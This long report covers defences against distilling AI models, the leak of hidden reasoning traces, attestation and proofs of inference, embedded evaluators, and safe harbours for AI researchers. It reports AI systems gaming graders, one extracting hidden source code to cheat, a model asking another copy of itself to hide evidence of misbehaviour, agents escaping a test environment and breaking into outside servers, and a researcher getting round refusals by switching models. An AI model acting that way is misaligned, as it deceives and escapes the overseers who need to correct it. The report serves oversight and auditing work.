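If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

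pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 0.6% chance of getting at least one correct answer, so reinforcement learning will usually have nothing to reward. If distillation raises its success rate to 2%, that chance becomes 73%, and reinforcement learning can reward the successes. A rough trace may be enough to get a student this far.

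Javaheri and colleagues first retested a defence from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025), which alters the teacher's choice of tokens to make its traces less useful for training. In a talk of the same name, the speaker reported that the method cut a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45% while the teacher still answered 80% of the questions correctly. The altered traces looked mostly normal, with oddities such as computer codes in a maths problem about schoolchildren.

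The retest used a student with 0.5 billion parameters and three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered traces, and they did better than a student that had received no distillation. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and no provider would sell a model damaged that badly. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

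They then tested the defence providers use, which is to replace the trace with a summary. They used a weak model to turn summaries and final answers into approximate traces, and trained student models on those. They tried this first with an open teacher model, whose real traces they could use for comparison, and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, students trained on approximate traces improved about as much as those trained on full ones.

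This seems to contradict the results from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies compared exact traces with the summaries themselves, while Javaheri and colleagues used the summaries to build something more like a trace. The subject may also matter, because the companies tested coding and security, where approximate traces may be less useful than in maths. *TraceForge* (2026) describes earlier work in which students sometimes learned more from reconstructed traces than from the originals, but did worse on coding.

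The student models that received both kinds of training also had at most 3 billion parameters, because the researchers could not afford to train larger ones. The researchers did show that a defence can look effective and then fail after more training. It remains uncertain whether a company could use summaries to bring a very large model close to the best commercial ones.

If it could, a provider would have to withhold summaries too, or leave steps out of its answers. Either would hurt honest customers, such as a mathematician who needs every step of a proof, even though a copier could train on those steps. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that examine many requests together might work better. Anthropic gives a similar reason for looking at groups of accounts. It says that one request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of coordinated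 accounts suggest a campaign. This kind of detection takes no information from ordinary customers unless the provider mistakes them for copiers.

### The leak of August 2026

For a short time, outsiders could compare summaries with the reasoning they summarized. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported a flaw that exposed hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They told the companies before publishing. All three acknowledged the report, and the attacks in it no longer work.

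The researchers had no original traces to check against, so they compared the token counts of their recovered traces with the counts the providers had reported, using 120 programming problems per model. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and 82 to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the reported length. This is good evidence that the recovered traces were complete, though their wording could still differ from the originals. It also suggests that the reported counts were about right.

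The recovered reasoning was roughly five times as long as the summaries that customers received. But length is a poor measure of a summary's accuracy. A summary a fifth as long as the trace might keep everything important if the trace is repetitive, or it might omit the one sentence that explains a mistake. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to mark the important steps in many traces and count how many appear in the summaries. They can't do this for a closed model without the full traces.

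The leak also showed that hidden reasoning can harm the developers it is hidden from. Some developers had published records of their work with AI agents that included the reasoning in encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues examined 315,320 of these blocks and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The developers could not read the blocks, so they could not know what to remove before publishing.

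Some of the researchers' findings support the providers, however. A trace could contain dangerous information even when the model had refused the request in its final answer, so publishing every trace in full would give some users what the refusal was meant to withhold. This is a better safety argument for hiding some traces than the fear of copying, because it doesn't depend on what a rival might do later.

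### What researchers can still study

In the example of 2,021, a researcher might see any of three things:

| Text available | What it contains | What a researcher can study |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The failed divisions and the step from 45² to 43 × 47 | Where a mistake began; whether the model considered how it would be graded; what a summary omits |
| Summary | "The model tried small divisors and then factored the number" | The general approach |
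| Answer only | 47 | Whether the answer is right and how it changes with the question |

Many studies of a model need only its final answers. A researcher can measure how often it makes arithmetic mistakes, or test whether it treats two groups of people differently, by sending many questions and comparing the answers. Summaries of its reasoning help a little more, for example by showing that the model misread a question.

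Safety testers often need the full trace because a model can give a good answer for a bad reason. If a model's repair to a program passes every test, the model may have found the fault, or it may have worked out which cases the grader would check and written code for only those. An expert might be able to tell which by reading the code. But if a model refuses to help with a crime, the refusal looks the same whether the model would always refuse or refuses only when it infers that someone is testing it.

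In one recovered trace, an agent was thinking about the grader that was scoring its work. In another, a model was reasoning about its own alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matched what its developers wanted. Panfilov and colleagues say the leak allowed researchers to check long-standing ideas about hidden reasoning against real traces. Before that, they had to guess from summaries. The examples show that final answers can leave out such reasoning, though a few striking cases cannot show how common it is.

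Traces can also help outsiders examine the accusations of copying. When the researchers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the beginning of a Claude trace, Kimi continued the reasoning and answered in a style more like Claude's. They found no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling. Training Kimi on Claude's traces would explain this result, but the result doesn't prove that Moonshot did so, since Kimi might have learned Claude's style from text that other people had published.

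Researchers can still read the traces of open models, which is enough for studying reasoning in general. But a result from an open model may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or the newest Claude, which were trained differently. Limits on distillation can also make it harder to build open models for research. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo models partly on outputs from closed ones, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

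Even a full trace is not a complete record of how a model reached its answer. *TraceForge* makes this point, and *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) cites research in which leading models often failed to mention hints that had influenced them. Researchers can look for these omissions by asking the same questions with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answers to 40 questions but the model mentions it in only ten of those traces, the other 30 leave out something that affected the answer.

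A trace in which a model plans to cheat is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but an innocent-looking trace is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Researchers need full traces to measure how unreliable traces are, though providers could cite that unreliability to argue that outsiders lose less than they think. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, researchers can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

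Researchers also need far fewer traces than copiers do. Panfilov and colleagues checked their results with 120 problems per model, while the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February report involved more than 150,000 exchanges. A provider could probably let a research group read a few hundred full traces without giving a rival much to train on. But it could not safely offer the same to every account, because a copier with 15,000 accounts could collect 4.5 million traces by taking 300 from each.

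## Can verified access replace the leaks?

A provider can replace a leak with agreed access, for example by letting a research group read a few hundred full traces. Attestation and proofs of inference are more technical replacements that let a customer check which model produced an answer without relying on logprobs or timing. All three need the provider's help to set up, but they differ in how much control the provider keeps afterwards.

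### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. The operator can run a program there but cannot read or change it. Recent Nvidia chips extend this protection to the GPU, where most of the model's computation runs.

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could serve a model this way:

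1. The provider loads the operating system, the serving software and the model into the protected environment.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the first software to load. That software checks the hash of the disk, and the serving program then checks the hash of the model's parameters.
3. The hardware signs the result with a key that customers can trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the signed value with a published one.
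5. The program inside the environment creates its own encryption key, which lets customers confirm that they are connected to that program and not to another server.

Attestation can detect when a provider advertises an open model at full precision but secretly loads a 4-bit version, which the text-only tests could not do reliably. Anyone can download the genuine model and compute its hash. The 4-bit file has a different hash, so the check fails on the first request, even if the provider has served that version from the start.

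### What a matching hash leaves open

Nobody outside OpenAI can compute the correct hash for GPT-6 Astra. Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as an alias for one set of parameters, so that customers can at least confirm that the hash never changes. Customers would then notice a silent update, but not a compressed version that the company had sold since launch. Tracking a model's answers over time has the same limitation. An evaluator who tested the model before launch could help by publishing the hash of the version tested.

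A matching hash also doesn't show whether a model is safe, since a model that gives dangerous advice can have a matching hash too. It can't confirm the provider's claims about the model's training data or test scores either.

Customers also need to know what the serving program does, so Cai and colleagues say it must be open source. Otherwise a matching value would show only that the same unknown program was running. That program might add hidden instructions to every prompt or pass some requests to another model.

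Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. The hardware has to withstand tampering by the provider, which may have physical access to it, and researchers have broken earlier kinds of secure hardware. An eavesdropper can still see packet sizes and response times, because the answer leaves the protected environment as an ordinary encrypted stream.

### What secure hardware costs

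Secure hardware slows a model mainly because the machine has to encrypt data travelling between its chips. Researchers have measured very different losses in throughput, the number of tokens or requests a server can handle in a given time. The main 2026 tests are *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid).

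| Test | Nvidia chip | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one request at a time | H100 | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | H100 | 2.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter model | H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |

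Wang and colleagues give higher figures for the same measurements, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower speed. The first token also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive in Wang and colleagues' tests, and 9 to 16% longer in Cai and colleagues' tests.

A provider that now needs 1,000 GPUs would have to buy about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss, 212 more for a 17.5% loss, and 667 more for a 40% loss. A large provider could easily afford 31 more GPUs but might refuse to buy 667.

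Asad and Grunseid trace much of the larger slowdown to software. A model's software may send the GPU well over a hundred small commands for each step of the answer, and encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second to each command. In a synthetic test, sending the commands separately made each step take 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. Recording them once and sending them as a single unit reduced the difference to 4%. The explanation is convincing, but both researchers work at a company called Confidential.ai, so it would help if someone else repeated the result.

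None of this shows how well the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed it was secure and did not measure how long attestation itself takes. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot switched off. This feature blocks unauthorised software when a machine starts.

Providers do not have to build the hardware themselves. Wang and colleagues used a machine that anyone can rent from Google Cloud, and Cai and colleagues built a working API endpoint with attestation. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, so that its devices send requests only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple did this to protect users' privacy, but customers could use the same mechanism to check which model they are using.

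### Proving the computation

A proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It then produces a proof that those parameters, applied to the customer's prompt, lead to a given answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the parameters.

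Checking a calculation without repeating it may sound impossible, but a random test can come very close. In the four-token model from the section on logprobs, the last layer turns the hidden vector (2, 1) into the scores 2, 1, 3 and 1. Once the provider has committed to these scores, the checker picks a random number for each token, for example 5, 2, 3 and 4. The checker multiplies each score by its random number and adds the results:

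5 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 25

The checker then combines the rows of the table W using the same random numbers:

5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1) = (12, 1)

Multiplying this row by the hidden vector gives 12 × 2 + 1 × 1, which is also 25. If the provider had changed the third score from 3 to 4, the first total would have been 28 and the two totals would not match.

The check saves much more computation in a real model. With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, computing the last layer takes about 131 million multiplications. Checking it takes about 36,000, once the checker has combined the rows.

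The checker in this example can see W and the hidden vector. A zero-knowledge proof has to work without revealing such numbers and has to cover every layer of the model, so producing it takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large models as substantial and cite zkLLM, a 2024 system whose developers reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That is too long to wait for a chatbot's reply. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading commercial models are probably much larger.

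A provider would not have to prove every answer, however. It could commit to all its answers and let an auditor choose a few at random to prove later. If a fraction q of the answers came from the wrong model and the auditor checked n of them:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours of computing. One customer with a small bill couldn't justify that, but an auditor acting for thousands of customers could.

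Proofs don't require trusting a chip manufacturer, but they have the same limits as attestation when the model is closed. A customer can confirm that the provider used the parameters it committed to, but not that these belong to the model it advertised. Hoque and colleagues, who recommend proofs or secure hardware for checking bills, say the overhead at scale is still unclear.

### Giving evaluators more than an API

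Neither technique shows how a model behaves. An evaluator has to test that, and the available tests depend on the level of access, as Casper and colleagues set out:

| Access | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Standard test questions; trial-and-error searches for harmful answers |
| Token probabilities | Searches that use the probabilities as a guide |
| Parameters and internal calculations | More efficient searches; study of how the model works inside; retraining to look for hidden abilities |
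| Documents, code and training data | Checks on how the developer built the model; new tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

An evaluator with access only to prompts and answers may also misread a good result. A model might answer a test question correctly because the question was in its training data, and the evaluator may not be able to tell without seeing that data. A hiring model could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

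But deeper access cannot replace ordinary queries, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats as the minimum for an audit. Queries matter a great deal for detecting model substitution, because an evaluator could study a model's parameters closely without learning which model the company's public API was serving to customers.

OpenAI's arrangement with METR shows what evaluators can gain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning traces. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also estimated the length of software task at which the model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.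 METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company that no logprob or timing test could have revealed, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

In return, the contract gave OpenAI considerable control over what METR could publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and its report needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

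### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

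OpenAI announced its first pilots in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will be able to read raw reasoning traces and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

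Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because outsiders can test released models themselves but have no other way to learn about internal ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo has a similar right to describe the limits of its work. Readers will therefore know where some information is missing, even if they can't see the information itself.

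In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the pilots fall well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

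According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests first, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

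### When the law requires access

Laws can force a company to accept an audit. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. But Casper and colleagues point out that calls for audits often leave open how much access the auditor should get. If a law doesn't specify this, a company could comply by offering an ordinary API account.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Under the code, companies should also give some outside evaluators free access to these models after release, including to their reasoning traces where available.

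Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an API or other means. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers exist to enforce the Act and investigate serious risks, so they do little to help a customer who suspects that a provider has quietly compressed a model.

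### Checking without the provider's consent

Anyone with an account can test a public API unannounced, and the substitutes preserve this advantage to different degrees:

| Method | What the provider has to do first | Whether the provider knows about the check |
|---|---|---|
| Test through the public API | Leave the necessary outputs and settings available | Only if it recognises the auditor or the prompts |
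| Attestation | Install the hardware and publish the expected values | Perhaps, if few customers ask for the signed statement |
| Proof of selected answers | Build the proof system and commit to its answers | Yes, but too late to change the answers |
| Evaluator under contract | Agree to the staff, the access and the rules on publication | Yes |
| Regulator with legal powers | Nothing, although it may resist | Yes |

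Attestation comes closest to keeping this advantage. The provider has to agree only once, and then any customer can check a connection without asking permission. The check uses no special test prompts that a dishonest provider could recognise. Such a provider might still notice who requests the signed statement and send everyone else to a cheaper model, so the check works best if ordinary software runs it automatically for every customer.

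With proofs, the auditor deals with the problem by announcing which answers to check only after the provider has committed to them. A provider that has already cheated can refuse to supply the proof, but it can't go back and use the right model.

Contracts with evaluators give the provider much more warning, because it knows who is coming, what they will study and when they will leave. That warning is a problem when evaluators want to check what customers receive, since the provider could serve the right model during the evaluation and a cheaper one afterwards. It matters much less for questions about training or past incidents, where evaluators can examine existing records if the provider hands them over. A regulator with the legal power to demand access doesn't need the provider's consent, but its request still gives the provider warning.

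A provider can end attestation or a voluntary contract with an evaluator, just as it can withdraw logprobs. Customers would notice missing attestations at once, but they might not hear that the provider had declined to renew a contract unless the evaluator was free to say so.

Access under contract could replace leaked reasoning traces for many safety studies, and attestation could replace logprobs for checking the identity of open models. A customer who suspects a provider that offers neither must still rely on what the public API reveals.

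## Who is allowed to test?

Anyone with an account can test a public API, but the provider decides who keeps an account. It can forbid certain tests in its terms of service, check customers' identities and ban accounts for suspicious activity. These measures make a service harder to study even if its outputs stay the same. Providers aim them mainly at hackers and people trying to copy models, but an auditor's requests can look very similar to theirs.

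### Why an audit can look like copying

Copiers and auditors both send automated, unusual requests, for different reasons:

| Pattern | Why a copier might produce it | Why an auditor might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-identical prompts | To collect training examples of one skill | To measure small changes in a model's answers |
| Several accounts working together | To get round limits and bans | To check whether customers share a cache |
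| Strange or meaningless text | To trick a model into revealing its reasoning | To make sure the prompt is not already in a cache |
| A burst of requests after a new release | To copy the latest abilities | To test the model before people rely on it |
| Access through a reseller | To hide who is asking | To check what the reseller is serving |

Gu and colleagues ran their cache tests with long prompts of random letters, using one account as the victim and another as the stranger.

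Most audits need far fewer requests than a copying campaign, but research on a model's design can take more. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 40 million queries to find the hidden dimension of each gpt-3.5-turbo model they studied. All the copying that Anthropic reported in February involved about 16 million exchanges.

The copiers that OpenAI stopped in July 2026 had spread their prompts over thousands of users, so a provider can't safely ignore accounts that send only a few requests. To catch such copiers, it has to judge each account by the content of those requests and by the account's similarity to others. Even a small audit may look suspicious by those measures.

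### The providers' case for strict enforcement

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, for what it calls national security reasons. It says Chinese labs get around this by buying access from resellers that spread requests across large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests for copying Claude with other customers' ordinary requests, according to TechInformed. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

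Copiers also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of a House committee in February 2026 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek using "new, obfuscated methods" to copy American models. A provider that waits for proof before banning an account may lose much of what it is trying to protect.

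Providers can't simply exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher either, since people have already abused Anthropic's research programmes.

This is a good case for acting on suspicion, provided people the company blocks by mistake can get their accounts back. War on the Rocks points out that enforcement has limits because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

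### What is known about blocked researchers

Providers publish figures on the copying they detect but say little about their mistakes. Anthropic's published false-alarm rate covers one filter and harmless requests in general, not researchers' requests. There appear to be no public figures on how many auditors any large provider has banned, or how many of them got their accounts back.

The evidence is therefore mostly anecdotal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. In the one case the paper describes, the company repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised other people's images. Losing accounts without a refund can quickly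 cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether those suspensions were reasonable. They also acknowledge that their informal discussions left out people the rules had deterred from doing this research.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to study how providers handle hidden reasoning. Codex stopped and required an identity check, including photographs of a driving licence. Green passed the check and continued. Later, both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code refused to help extract confidential information, so Green switched to Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which did not refuse.

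Green's experience shows a weakness of these checks. They delayed a researcher who had given OpenAI a real name, while anyone willing to use another company's model could avoid the refusals. Nobody banned Green, though, and one person's experience is little evidence of how often this happens.

### What the rules permit

In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common safety tests, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms let companies take legal action against researchers or close their accounts without explanation or appeal. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported that many AI companies still used legal restrictions to discourage outsiders from probing or reverse engineering their models.

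Two laws pose the main legal risk to researchers in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy may not cover all AI research.

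Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. In 2024 these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as gaining access to someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Anthropic's more recent disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, covers tests done "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report. The policy says researchers should do only what is needed to prove the vulnerability exists, and should not reveal it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI runs a network of outside testers, but it chooses the members and commissions the work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate OpenAI programme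 on safety and misuse.

These arrangements are reasonable for someone who has found a way to break into a system, but they work poorly for a customer who suspects model substitution. Secretly serving a compressed model is not a vulnerability the customer can report, and advance notice would give the provider time to switch back. It is unclear whether a policy like Anthropic's would protect this kind of test.

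### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two promises to researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws. The legal promise is not to sue them. The technical promise is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to reinstate any account suspended by mistake. The company would not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid other people's data.

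Researchers are hard to tell from people trying to copy a model. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers, give them access through institutional API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, researchers who lose their accounts could appeal, preferably to independent reviewers.

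Institutional keys would be hard for copiers to abuse, since a network of 20,000 fake accounts could not easily get 20,000 university endorsements. But the provider would know exactly which requests came from researchers. Researchers studying a model's safety could use the keys, but anyone testing for substitution would still need an ordinary account and a fair appeals process.

Companies have adopted only parts of this proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

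That spring, researchers from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions published a broader plan. Besides safe harbours, they proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center to keep a public record of known flaws and of what developers had done about them. Stanford HAI quotes one of the researchers, Ruth Appel, as saying that a flaw in one AI system often exists in others too. This is true of side channels, since Gu and colleagues found shared caches at seven providers. A central body could have passed one report to all of them.

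HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. The scheme is voluntary. Companies that join promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and to support them if someone else does. The promises that CyberScoop describes concern lawsuits, so it is unclear what happens to researchers' accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

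Under HackerOne's existing rules for security research, both sides in a disagreement about good faith must look to common practice in the field. This is fairer than leaving the decision to the company, but security researchers have had little reason to develop common practices for checking whether a company is serving the right model.

### Three ways of reporting a leak

Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI's permission and published only after the affected services had defences in place. This worked well for security, and OpenAI's confirmation made the findings more reliable. But the researchers could test only the models they had permission to test. Most worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so a less well-connected group might not have been given permission.

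The sizes of both gpt-3.5-turbo models were withheld at OpenAI's request. This may not have achieved much, because Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for another version at about the same time.

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues gave the providers 60 days to fix the leaks before publication, but they waited longer than that to publish. Most of the providers made changes. A deadline gives a provider time to fix a leak and a reason to do so, because the findings will be published anyway.

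Green had less success. Providers send customers' software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software returns with the next request. Green found that these copies also worked in other people's accounts, and that the length of a model's reasoning could reveal a secret. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, and Green sent the test scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green published *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on 29 May 2026.

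Green had mostly failed to make models reveal information they had been told to keep secret, and so thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable. But Green urged both companies to stop the blocks from working across accounts, arguing that it is better to fix a weakness before someone exploits it.

In early July, Panfilov and colleagues found that the blocks still worked across accounts and used them to recover hidden reasoning. They informed the providers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, and by August new defences had stopped their attacks. Green's project had taken a weekend, while theirs used about $30,000 of API credits.

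Companies can't treat every oddity as an emergency, and Green had not demonstrated any serious harm. But the providers fixed the flaw only after a team had extracted reasoning on a large scale, which their detection systems are meant to prevent. A researcher who followed Anthropic's policy and did only enough to prove the flaw might have received the same reply as Green. The delay may also have mattered because copiers were trying to obtain OpenAI's hidden reasoning that July, whether or not they used the same flaw.

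Even the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose might not have covered all of this work. Its rules would require researchers who come across other people's confidential data to stop testing and report it, and some of the blocks that Panfilov and colleagues decoded contained other people's passwords.

In each of these cases, outsiders found a leak in a provider's system, and their work led to a fix. But the providers had their own reasons to fix these leaks, which exposed either company secrets or customers' data. They have less reason to help outsiders whose findings may embarrass them. For example, no provider confirmed any of the model changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected.

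### Government action on distillation

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. It commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies, developing best practices for detecting copying and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable. According to The Next Web, the memorandum sets out policy but no binding rules. It also recognises that distillation has legitimate uses, as the think tank IAPS notes in *AI Distillation Attacks*. That recognition helps people who train models, but it doesn't help auditors, because they aren't training models.

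The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act a day earlier. The bill would require the government to identify foreign copiers, list them publicly and consider trade restrictions, and would allow the president to impose sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article argues that companies' own defences cannot stop the copying, because Chinese labs gain a great deal from it and risk very little. But it concedes that the public debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies that were copied. Its account of the memorandum and the bill mentions no protection for outside testers.

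The bill targets people who query a model to replicate it or train a competitor, and who use fake credentials, evade access controls or break the terms of service to do so. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*, the government could infer their intent from the number and timing of their queries, their focus on particular abilities, their use of coordinated accounts and any match between the queries and a rival's development schedule. An audit could show all of these signs except the match with a rival's schedule.

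An American university would still face little direct risk, because auditors don't train competing models and the sanctions are for foreign entities. A researcher at a Chinese university who audits American models might have more reason to worry. All auditors also face an indirect risk. An article in Just Security recommends letting AI companies share the signatures of fraudulent account networks with each other, which they hesitate to do because of antitrust law. If one company mistook an auditor for someone copying its model, others might then block the same person.

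The bill text published by the U.S. Congress calls model training a "legitimate research method" if it follows the terms set by the model's owner. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June repeats that wording. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports the bill overall, objects that the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it depends so heavily on terms of service. Under the bill, a provider could narrow what counts as legitimate research by rewriting its terms.
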